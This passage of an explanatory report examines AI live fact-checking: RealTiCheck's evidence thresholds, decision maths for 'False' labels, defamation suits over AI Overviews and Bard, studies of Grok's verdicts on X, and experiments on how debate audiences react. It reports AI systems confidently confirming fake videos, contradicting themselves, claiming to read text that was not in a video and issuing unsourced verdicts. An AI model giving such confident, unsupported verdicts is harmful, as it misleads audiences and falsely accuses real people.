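Arya and colleagues designed RealTiCheck for claims less than 24 hours old. It searches the web for related news, filters the results, and uses language models to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The only two verdicts are that the evidence supports the claim or that it does not.

Filtering improved the system's score on benchmark claims by 5.9% when it kept only mainstream news, 14.7% when it kept only relevant documents, and 19.1% when it did both. Irrelevant pages seem to have hurt the score more than pages from obscure outlets did. A mainstream-news filter could also throw out something useful, such as a police department's note that it had changed how it counts crimes.

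The system then applies a threshold, which is in effect the share of the evidence that must support a claim before the system calls it supported. Suppose it finds ten relevant articles about the 12% claim and four support it. The verdict is "supported" if the threshold is 25% and "not supported" if it is 75%. LiveFC's majority vote amounts to a threshold of about 50%. Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that majority voting often did worse than a threshold chosen for the task.

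To test the system, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 new claims over six days, using the evidence available at the time.

| Test | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark claims | Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict | 0.81 |
| New claims, 75% threshold | Precision for "supported" | 0.88 |
| New claims, 25% threshold | F1 for "supported" | 0.83 |
| New claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous | F1 for "supported" | 0.87 |

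The 0.81 was higher than the scores of comparable earlier systems. The 0.83 is harder to judge because it depends on the share of new claims that the fact-checkers found to be supported. If that share was 71%, a program that answered "supported" every time would also have scored 0.83. The 0.87 comes from easier claims, which the fact-checkers all agreed on.

### How often is a "false" verdict right?

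A precision of 0.88 means that when RealTiCheck called a claim supported, the fact-checkers agreed 88% of the time. A debate broadcaster would care more about the other verdict, because it can produce a false accusation. The headline scores for new claims all concern "supported" verdicts, and a system could score 0.88 on those while doing well or badly on the other verdict.

To see why, suppose that the fact-checkers found 100 of the 174 claims supported. Here are two imaginary systems, one that rarely answers "supported" and one that does so often:

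| | Cautious system | Generous system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it calls supported | 50 | 100 |
| Of those, correct | 44 (88%) | 88 (88%) |
| Claims it calls not supported | 124 | 74 |
| Of those, correct | 68 (55%) | 62 (84%) |

Nearly half of the cautious system's "not supported" verdicts are wrong, although the system looks safer. Raising the evidence threshold increases the share of these verdicts that are wrong, because the claims it moves out of "supported" had a fair amount of evidence behind them and are more likely to be accurate than the claims already rated "not supported". A threshold of 75% makes endorsements more trustworthy, but it would also increase the number of false accusations if a channel displayed every other claim as "False".

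A "not supported" claim may still be true. At nine in the evening, a true claim about figures from two o'clock may have little support because few people have written about it yet. A live system would need to find evidence against a claim before calling it false, and abstain when it finds no evidence either way.

This matters less when the verdicts go to fact-checkers instead of viewers. pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen*, a German news agency report, describes RealTiCheck as a way to free fact-checkers to concentrate on the harder claims.

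*NewsBench* (2026), a test of the quality of AI news reporting, provides some evidence on wrong "false" verdicts. An AI judge and human experts rated the same claims, and reviewers looked at more than 200 that the AI called "false" and the experts called "true". In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim, for instance, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. In the other 40%, at least 80 claims, the AI was apparently just wrong. Calculating the share of the AI's "false" verdicts that were correct would also require knowing how many of them the experts agreed with.

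Loose wording also makes live speech hard to rate. In the Iran example, the word "all" made the claim inaccurate, but a politician who used it loosely in an answer might reasonably feel that a bare "False" was unfair.

### Deriving the threshold

The cost of each mistake determines how sure a system should be. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *A* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed falsehood. If the system shows "False", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it shows nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. Showing "False" is better when

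(1 − *p*)*A* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed falsehood, the threshold is 90%. Flagging ten claims that are each 90% likely to be false would, on average, catch nine falsehoods and make one false accusation, so the harm prevented would equal the harm done. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to measure either one separately.

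| Cost of a false accusation compared with a missed falsehood | Show "False" only above |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |
| Nineteen times as much | 95% |

*M* is only the part of a false claim's harm that the rating would have prevented. If a false claim about crime would mislead a million voters and a label would correct a tenth of them, *M* is the harm of misleading 100,000 people. If viewers ignore the label, *M* is very small, which raises the threshold.

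The rule also works only if *p* is well calibrated. Suppose a system shows "False" whenever its estimate reaches 90%, but only 75% of those claims are false. If *A* is nine times *M*, every 100 labels would prevent 75 units of harm and cause 225, so the channel would do better to show no labels.

We can't simply use RealTiCheck's evidence share as *p*, because in the first hours of a story all the articles may repeat the same press release.

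A system that learns from published fact-checks can also badly overestimate the chance that a claim is false, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rated a claim True or Mostly True. If a system learned from such an archive, treating the other 89% as false, and gave a claim a 97% chance of being false, the same evidence would justify only about 50% in a debate where 20% of statements are false.

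One way to avoid false accusations is to build a system that usually stays silent when it is unsure. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes one that runs on the user's own device and checks spoken claims against written rules in under two seconds each. It reached 80.1% accuracy on claims about traffic stops, with what the developers class as serious errors on 3.5% of claims. Without further tuning, it reached 87.8% and 3.4% on claims about allergies, so most of its mistakes were milder. At that rate, it would still make one or two serious errors in a debate with 48 claims, and debate claims are harder to check because no fixed rulebook contains the answers. The developers have not yet built a labelled test set of real speech.

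### The value of waiting

The formula compares showing "False" now with never showing it, but a system can also wait. Suppose a claim is 80% likely to be false, and a false accusation does 9 units of harm and a missed falsehood does 1. Showing "False" immediately has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and never showing it has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the facts will be clear by morning, and half of the harm from a false claim happens overnight, waiting has the lowest expected harm, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

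New software makes the overnight option more useful. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 new photos from X while he slept. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition did not reach shops until June 2005. Caulfield thinks all fact-checkers will be supervising work like this by mid-2027, but he says the results need human validation and gives no error rate.

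Some false claims, however, do much of their damage almost at once. *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) cites research in which some very viral false claims reached half of their spread within ten minutes, while checking one difficult claim by hand can take a day to two weeks. If 90% of the harm happens overnight, waiting in the example above gives a loss of 0.72, hardly better than never showing the rating. Even then, showing "False" at once would be the worst choice, because the claim is not yet likely enough to be false.

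### A candidate, a private person and a health warning

If an AI system wrongly rates a candidate's true statement as false during a televised debate, everyone watching sees the mistake, perhaps a few days before they vote. The opponent's campaign can use the rating in an advertisement that evening. Because the rating appears to come from a neutral source, viewers have less reason to discount it than an attack from a rival. If these mistakes hurt one party more, many of its supporters will stop believing the correct ratings too.

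The opposing argument is that a candidate with a microphone, a staff and a crowd of reporters can answer a false accusation better than almost anyone. Missing a falsehood can also do serious harm, because later corrections reach fewer voters, and those who have already voted can't change their votes.

The false accusation still looks worse than the missed falsehood, because other people are already trying to catch the candidate's falsehoods. The opponent can object, and newsrooms will check the transcript overnight, but few of them will check the software's verdicts as carefully. Treating a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed falsehood would be a reasonable starting point, though nobody has measured the ratio. A broadcaster who thinks candidates can easily defend themselves might prefer three times.

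When the speaker is a private person, rating a true claim false is more clearly the worse mistake. Suppose a tenant tells a televised council meeting that her landlord left the building without heating for two weeks. She complained by phone, but nobody wrote it down, so the system finds no complaint in the city's records and rates her claim false. She has no press office to dispute the rating, and the clip may turn up whenever an employer searches for her name. Language models also tend to check local news less well than national news, so mistakes are more likely.

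The landlord might reply that he is a private person too, and that he can lose tenants over a false claim about him. That harm is real, but if the system gives no rating, he is no worse off than he would have been at any other council meeting. The audience is also usually small, which keeps *M* low. It would be sensible not to rate private people at all. Verum Signal follows this rule at press conferences, where it checks only the claims of listed officials.

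Health claims are different because people may act on them within the hour. Suppose that, after a contamination scare, a water company's spokesperson says at six o'clock that tap water is safe to drink. If the claim is false and the system does not rate it false, people will drink contaminated water that evening. If it is true and the system rates it false, they will boil water for no reason. If drinking contaminated water is four times as bad as boiling clean water, the formula gives a threshold of only 20%.

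Suppose a local doctor says the water is unsafe before the company has confirmed anything. Wrongly rating this claim false leads people to drink unsafe water, while failing to flag it when it is false only makes them boil water unnecessarily. If the two harms are weighted as before, the system should rate the doctor's claim false only when it is more than 80% likely to be false. This is consistent with the first case, because in both the audience should boil its water whenever the chance of contamination is above 20%. A single "high-stakes" setting that made the system quicker to rate any claim false would protect people in the first case and endanger them in the second.

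With a 20% threshold, the system could also label a claim "False" when it is 75% likely to be true. "False" is the wrong word for such a claim, even if a warning is useful. "Not yet confirmed: keep boiling water" would protect people just as well without accusing the spokesperson of anything. For urgent claims, the system should usually show the uncertainty and the precaution, and use "False" only for claims it has good evidence against.

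### Who sees the retraction

A fast correction reduces the harm of a false accusation. Suppose *A* is nine times *M* before any correction, and retracting a wrong label undoes half the harm. *A* then falls to 4.5 times *M*, and the threshold falls from 90% to about 82%. A channel that corrects its mistakes well can therefore justify showing more ratings.

A retraction helps only if it reaches the people who saw the mistake. Most of them are still watching five minutes later, so a notice of the same size in the same place, naming the candidate and the claim, would reach them. By the next morning the audience has scattered. If 48 million people see a wrong label and a tenth of them see the correction, more than 43 million are left with the wrong verdict. Screenshots and short clips of the label make this worse because the channel can't edit them.

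A channel needs to decide in advance who can withdraw a rating and how quickly. Candidates' staff should be able to phone someone with that authority. When the system has misread a source, that person should also look for other ratings that used it. The channel should keep the original verdict and the reason for the change on its website, so that anyone can count its mistakes.

James Keene's lawsuit against Google alleges an extreme case of an AI system's mistakes going uncorrected. Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, is the subject of the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that he complained that month and that Google apologised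 privately and called it an unknown error. He also alleges that the summaries made false statements about him until late September 2026, including a claim in June that he was serving life in a North Carolina prison. These allegations are unproven, but a private apology would not have reached the people who had read the summaries.

### Defamation suits over AI statements

Judges have begun to rule on false statements that AI systems generate about people and companies. The three cases below involve search summaries and a chatbot, not truth ratings, but they are relevant to defences that a rating company would probably use.

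In a ruling reported in June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich rejected the defence that Google's AI Overviews only pass on what the software finds. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, after the AI confused them with other companies and drew connections that appeared in none of the pages it linked to (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it holds. Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). A live rating is also a conclusion that software draws from other people's pages, so links to sources might not protect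 a broadcaster in Germany from liability.

Another defence is a disclaimer. In the Keene case, Google argued that its summaries were starting points for research rather than statements of fact, and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of the case go ahead (also covered in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026). The parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and he could not settle that at that stage. A broadcaster could keep its notice on screen throughout, but it would have trouble arguing that a large red "False" was only a starting point for research.

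In the United States, the most important defence is probably the standard of proof. Public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people generally have to show only carelessness. The court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, so his case depends heavily on his complaints to Google. He argues that Google failed to take reasonable steps for seventeen months after he told it about the errors.

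The minutes after the first complaint about a live rating are important. A candidate would find it hard to sue over a wrong label that the channel had no reason to doubt. The candidate would have a much stronger case if their staff had sent the channel the FBI's warning about the figures and the channel had left the label up all week.

The activist Robby Starbuck is trying to prove actual malice using a chatbot's statements about itself. He says that Google's Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and told him that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit go ahead, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She called the theory "sensational" but thought it too early to rule out that an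 AI tool could understand its own programming. Calvert (2026) also discusses the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Bard's statements look weak as evidence, because chatbots can invent explanations of their own behaviour as easily as they invent accusations. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, which he later dropped.

All three rulings came early in the litigation, so they don't establish what a company would finally have to pay. The statements at issue were also accusations of crime or fraud. Rating a candidate's crime statistic "False" is much milder, but a lie score beside the candidate's face would be closer to those accusations.

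The threat of a lawsuit also gives broadcasters a reason to set the threshold higher than the public would want. A channel may have to pay damages for a false accusation, but it is unlikely to be sued for missing a falsehood. The pressure would be strongest when the speaker is rich or known for suing, so the same system might treat two candidates differently. A channel could guard against this by publishing its threshold before the debate and applying it to every speaker.

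## Grok's public verdicts on X

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to reply to a post, tag the chatbot Grok and ask "is this true?" Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers publicly beneath the question, without an editor. It mostly rates written posts, so it rarely has to transcribe speech or identify speakers. But its answers are the largest public record of AI verdicts, and many of them concern politics and war.

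### From a tag to a verdict

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from Grok's first three months on X. About 18% of the requests asked Grok to verify something. Another 37% asked for information, and the rest included arguments, jokes and requests for pictures. About 77% of the users appeared only once, though a random sample misses many requests from regular users.

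Grok answers quickly, with a median reply time of under three minutes in that sample. *Fact-check?*, by Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren, found that by early 2026 the median reply to a verification request took 59 seconds. But Bobek and colleagues found that the median verification request arrived six hours after the post it was about, so most of these verdicts are not live in the way a label during a debate would be.

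Most of Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. A wrong reply therefore usually does much less harm than a wrong label on a debate broadcast, and a correct one does less good. Popular posts are the exception, because hundreds of people may ask Grok about the same one.

### Who asks, and about whom

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.6 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival company's bot that worked the same way, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

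Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's summary of the paper. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, and Grok did so despite its owner's complaints about the mainstream media.

That result may mean that Republican-leaning accounts posted more false claims on X in those months, as earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people also suggested. Or the bots may have inherited a slant from their sources. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, notes that Grok still relies on outlets Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. The panels' ratings favour the first explanation, because a bot's choice of sources could not have influenced them.

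### Agreement with hired fact-checkers

The paper has gone through several versions, and its best-known result has changed. The February 2026 version used 100 posts. The fifth version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds Lin and Pennycook as authors. It uses 188 posts that both bots had answered and that three hired professionals rated true, false or uncertain.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
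|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 188 |
| Two fact-checkers agree with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Grok agrees with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

Unlike the earlier version, the newer one does not support the claim that Grok is clearly worse than a human fact-checker. More than half of the change came from the human fact-checkers, who agreed with each other less often on the larger set. Grok's own rate rose by only 3.4 points, and chance can easily move a rate by that much on 100 posts.

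Grok's 58% agreement rate with fact-checkers does not mean that 58% of its verdicts were correct. If the fact-checkers agree with each other only 59% of the time, some of Grok's disagreements with them must be cases where the fact-checker was wrong or the post was unclear. The rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. When the fact-checker says "false", answering "uncertain" is a mild failure, but answering "true" could badly mislead an audience.

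In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6%. Unless the post was ambiguous, one of them must have been wrong each time they gave opposite ratings. At least one bot must therefore have made half or more of these errors, rating a true post false or a false post true on at least 6.8% of the posts. In a debate with 48 rated claims, that rate would produce about three such errors.

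The paper's first version also compared the bots with Community Notes, X's system for displaying volunteer-written notes on posts when raters with different viewpoints find them helpful. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading. When the post's claim is false, this is worse than saying nothing, because the bot has endorsed it. Some of these cases may not be plain errors, though, because a post can mislead while its central claim is true. Wack and Warren looked at 171 notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true. Of these, 57% called the central claim false, but 37% accepted or did not dispute it and objected to something else, such as the framing, missing context or a minor detail.

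A better version of Grok than the bot on X was available. When the researchers used Grok 4 through xAI's developer interface, it agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time on the 100 posts, the same rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A stronger model probably explains part of the difference. The later test may also have been easier, if the model could find articles written after the bot on X answered.

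### The experiment on beliefs

Renault and colleagues also tested whether such verdicts change what people believe, in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 American adults. Participants who saw fact-checks written by the AI models moved their beliefs towards the verdict, by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checks.

When the researchers named Grok as the author of a fact-check, participants' reactions depended on their political party, but naming Perplexity produced no such split. Trust in Grok was also sharply divided by party. Republicans were probably more receptive, since they use Grok more.

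An AI fact-check can persuade people in both parties on its content, but the name attached to it can undo part of that effect. A broadcaster could leave out the model's name, but viewers would still see the channel's logo, which may divide them just as much. They could also fairly complain that nobody had told them where the verdict came from. Perplexity's result suggests that naming the system does not always cause this problem, and Musk's role in politics may make Grok an extreme case.

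If people move towards whatever a fact-check concludes, one that wrongly calls a true claim false will lower their belief in that claim. The experiment used written fact-checks in a survey, and participants didn't have to follow a speaker at the same time, so a label shown during a debate could have a larger or smaller effect.

### How often Grok answers "true"

Wack and Warren studied a later period and asked how often the things people doubt are accurate. They collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of the replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". They dropped deleted posts and posts that were replies, then used Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

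Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Of all the posts that received a reply, Grok rated 40% true, 38% false and 20% mixed. For the other 2%, it declined to answer or said it could not verify the claim, which is a low rate for a system that people often ask about events from the same day.

The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own verdicts. To check them, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search model judge 600 of the posts without seeing Grok's answers. When Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are higher than the 58% agreement with fact-checkers partly because they exclude uncertain cases and partly because two models can make the same mistakes.

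If Perplexity was right whenever it disagreed with Grok, one in five of Grok's "false" verdicts was a false accusation. By the earlier formula, labels that are right 80% of the time do more good than harm only if a false accusation is less than four times as harmful as a missed falsehood.

Grok often gave readers little they could use to check its verdicts. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Almost 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and about 10% gave no evidence. On a debate broadcast, a label without a source would give the candidate's staff nothing specific to dispute.

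### Why flagging only falsehoods also misleads

Professional fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true", which Grok gave half the time. Wack and Warren found that 8% of 115,952 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". At 26 of these organisations, each with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

| Who gave the verdict | Share that were "true" or "not misleading" |
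|---|---|
| Grok, on posts that users asked about | 51.4% |
| Community Notes written on the same posts | 27.3% |
| Professional fact-checkers | 8.0% |

The main reason for the difference is probably who chooses the claims. Fact-checkers pick claims that look false, while Grok answers whatever users ask. At Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, 74% of verdicts are "true".

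Community Notes volunteers can classify a post on X as "not misleading", but X's rules bar those notes from appearing beneath the post. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called posts misleading (61% of ratings compared with 50%).

In March 2022 X stopped giving statuses such as "helpful" to notes that called a post "not misleading", explaining that raters often thought the post did not need a note. X's own data fit that explanation badly, since in 2021 raters gave this reason in 4% of their unfavourable ratings of these notes, compared with 17% for notes that called a post misleading. Later in 2022 X resumed giving "not misleading" notes statuses other than "helpful". It says it plans to let them earn "helpful", which a note needs to be displayed, but it had not done so by October 2026.

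A system that shows only "False" labels can mislead viewers about the statements it leaves unlabelled. Suppose 20 of the 100 statements in a debate are false, and a system checks them all and flags 12 of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of the 88 unlabelled statements, 8 (9%) are false, so viewers are right to trust an unlabelled statement more than before. Now suppose human fact-checkers have time for only three statements and flag all three as false. Of the other 97, 17 (18%) are false, so viewers learn almost nothing from the lack of a label. The two debates look much the same on screen, with labels on some statements and none on the rest.

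In experiments that Wack and Warren cite, warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, and other efforts against misinformation made people trust true information less. Marking accurate claims "supported" would help with both problems. If the candidate's sentence about crime is accurate and the mayor replies, "That's a lie", a system that flags only falsehoods will show nothing, and the accusation will go uncorrected. By Grok's judgement, about half of the posts that X users doubted enough to ask about were accurate, so such cases are probably not rare.

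Confirming claims is also risky, because a "supported" verdict could lend authority to a statement that has accurate numbers but is misleading in context. For example, someone might say that crime doubled when the increase came from a change in how the police counted it. Wack and Warren want researchers to test for this risk before platforms start displaying confirmations.

### The war of June 2025

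The most detailed record of Grok's failures covers the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, examined about 130,000 posts Grok made about the conflict over four days. Nearly half dealt with checking claims, images or videos.

One AI-generated video, which supposedly showed the ruins of Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok answered them 312 times, sometimes changing its answer within the same minute. In some replies it confirmed the strike, and in others it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. It also reported reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video,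 where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% said the damage was real but named a different airport. Grok began citing the note about a minute after its first known appearance and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few later answers still called the video real.

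An ordinary user sees only one of those 312 answers and can't tell that the next person may get the opposite one. A broadcaster could run the same question through its system several times and show a verdict only if the answers match. If each answer had an independent one-in-three chance of confirming the fake, a system that required five matching answers would wrongly confirm it about once in 240 tries and abstain about 86% of the time. Abstaining is probably the right result for a video that nobody has checked yet.

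Repeating the question does not help when a system makes the same mistake every time. In the same month, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, put it to 11 leading chatbots, and six repeated it as fact. The X accounts of Grok and Perplexity both rated it true, so comparing their answers would not have caught the error.

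Another fake video seemed to show buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly called it real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were genuine, but they described the war in general and did not show that the video was real. A system checking the crime sentence could make the same mistake by relying on accurate articles about crime in the city that do not show whether the sentence is true.

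Grok did better with a written claim. A post seen by over four million people said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify this. So Grok can abstain consistently, at least on a claim with no evidence behind it.

### What later tests found

The same kinds of error were still appearing in 2026. From February, shortly before publishing each fact check, Full Fact asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before the fact check came out. Grok made 23 of those 33, alone or along with other models. It mistook an AI-generated image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire for a photograph of a real arson attack, and a fire near Glasgow's main station for an Iranian missile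 strike on Tel Aviv.

Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so these results do not give an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website answered the same questions correctly. OpenAI said the test differed from what ordinary ChatGPT users experience. X did not comment. The objections are reasonable, but Grok has made similar mistakes on X itself. In September 2026 it repeatedly said that an altered photo from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photo, and Microsoft's Copilot found the evidence insufficient.

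Most of these failures involved pictures or video, including 27 of the 33 early errors Full Fact documented. But in Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was real, while almost 90% were about a stated fact, the kind of claim made in debates. The most embarrassing examples therefore probably make Grok look worse at checking speech than it would be. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for breaking news, but he thinks its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall and may improve with time.

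Some of that improvement comes from human fact-checkers. After the charity Full Fact published articles about Grok's errors, Grok corrected several of the errors, often citing the articles. In one case, though, it dropped an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani and then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York. During the war that began in February 2026, it cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking group. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports 3 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 560 by the ceasefire, in 17 languages. ASL19 is counting citations of Factnameh's own work, and a citation doesn't prove that the answer was right.

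Many of those replies were about a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Some users claimed that videos from the school were old footage from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh confirmed that key footage was real by tracing it to the school, and Grok passed that finding on.

Public AI verdicts may also be weakening the human work they depend on. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected what Community Notes activity would have been without Grok. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop but did not claim that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. The bots also cannot always read professional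 fact-checks. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites, and 22.6% did not know whether they did.

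## What live ratings do to audiences

In the experiment with Grok and Perplexity, people moved their beliefs towards the verdict they read. A viewer who sees "False" under the candidate's sentence about crime may also think less of the candidate, change their vote, or become suspicious of the next speaker. The candidate may choose the next claim more carefully. Researchers have tested several of these effects separately, mostly with written headlines and statements and only occasionally with video.

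### A banner under a governor's debate

In the closest test of an on-screen rating, the political scientist Wintersieck showed 321 people an edited version of a 2013 New Jersey governor's debate between Chris Christie, a Republican, and Barbara Buono, a Democrat. Nine groups also saw a fact-check banner at the bottom of the screen, which rated a candidate's statements as accurate, inaccurate or a mixture of the two and credited the rating to Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact.

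When the banner confirmed what a candidate had said, viewers thought the candidate had performed better and were more likely to name them the winner. When it contradicted the candidate, viewers thought they had performed worse and were less likely to name them the winner. Independents were 54% more likely to say they would vote for the Democrat after seeing her statements confirmed, and 40% less likely to say they would vote for the Republican after seeing his rated mostly false. Even strong Republicans became 12% less likely to back him. Which organisation the banner named made no difference.

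A "half true" rating had about the same effect as no rating. Viewers might therefore think no worse of a candidate who stretches a true figure. But Wintersieck measured opinions of the candidates, so viewers may still have learned something about the claim.

These effects are probably less precise than the percentages make them seem. The study split 321 people into about ten groups of around 30, and dividing those groups by party leaves only a few people in some subgroups. With groups that small, the study could also have missed a modest effect of "half true" ratings. The team whose work comes next reports that the participants were students.

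When a candidate's statements check out, Wintersieck describes the candidate as "being honest". If viewers also infer honesty from accuracy, they will take a fact-check of the crime sentence as a rating of the candidate's sincerity, which the system never examined.

### Accepting the correction and keeping the candidate

Two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign produced a different result about votes. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues first tested the effect of fact-checking Donald Trump's suggestion, in his convention speech, that crime was rising sharply. They surveyed 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some participants read a news article summarising Trump's claims, and others read the same article with FBI figures showing a long fall in violent crime. In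 two further versions, Trump's campaign chairman rejected the figures, and in one of those he also said that the FBI could not be trusted.

Participants then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a bigger increase. In the polling company's sample, the average among Trump supporters was 4.17 without the correction and 3.31 with it. The average was 3.62 when the chairman disputed the figures and 3.65 when he also attacked the FBI. His rebuttal weakened the correction but did not cancel it. A candidate could dispute a live rating within seconds by telling viewers it was wrong.

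In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to watch the first debate between Trump and Hillary Clinton and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Everyone read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and a random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. In the analysis of 825 Clinton and Trump supporters, the correction made beliefs more accurate by 0.34 points among Clinton's supporters and 0.54 among Trump's.

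Neither correction changed how people felt about Trump. Five days after the debate, his supporters who had seen the correction were slightly less likely to say he had won it, but just as likely to vote for him.

After reading the fact-check, Trump supporters rated federal crime statistics as less accurate (2.7 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.0), although they had just used those statistics to revise their own beliefs. A channel that corrects one party's candidate all evening might reduce its viewers' trust in the data it cites, even while each correction works. Labels can still influence people who distrust fact-checkers, though. Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans, led by Cameron Martel, in which warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28%, and reduced sharing by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

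### Why the two sets of results differ

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that Wintersieck found an effect on votes because she tested confirmations, while they tested only corrections. But her "mostly false" banners also affected votes, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The delay before the final survey does not explain the difference either, because in their crime experiment Nyhan and colleagues asked about Trump straight after the article and still found no change.

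How much people already knew about the candidates explains the difference better. By September 2016 almost every American had an opinion of Trump, which included his reputation for exaggeration, so one more false claim told them little. A student who had barely heard of Barbara Buono might have learned most of what they knew about her from one edited video and its banner. Nyhan and colleagues expect stronger effects in elections with less familiar candidates and weaker party loyalties. The small groups in Wintersieck's experiment may also have exaggerated the difference.

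If this explanation is right, live ratings would change the most votes in races for governor, mayor or city council. Those races also get the fewest published fact-checks, and language models tend to check local news less well than national news. Wrong ratings would then be most common where they could do the most damage to a candidate. In a presidential debate, a wrong "False" under the crime sentence would probably lose the candidate few votes, but it would still misinform viewers about crime.

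### When a chatbot writes the fact-check

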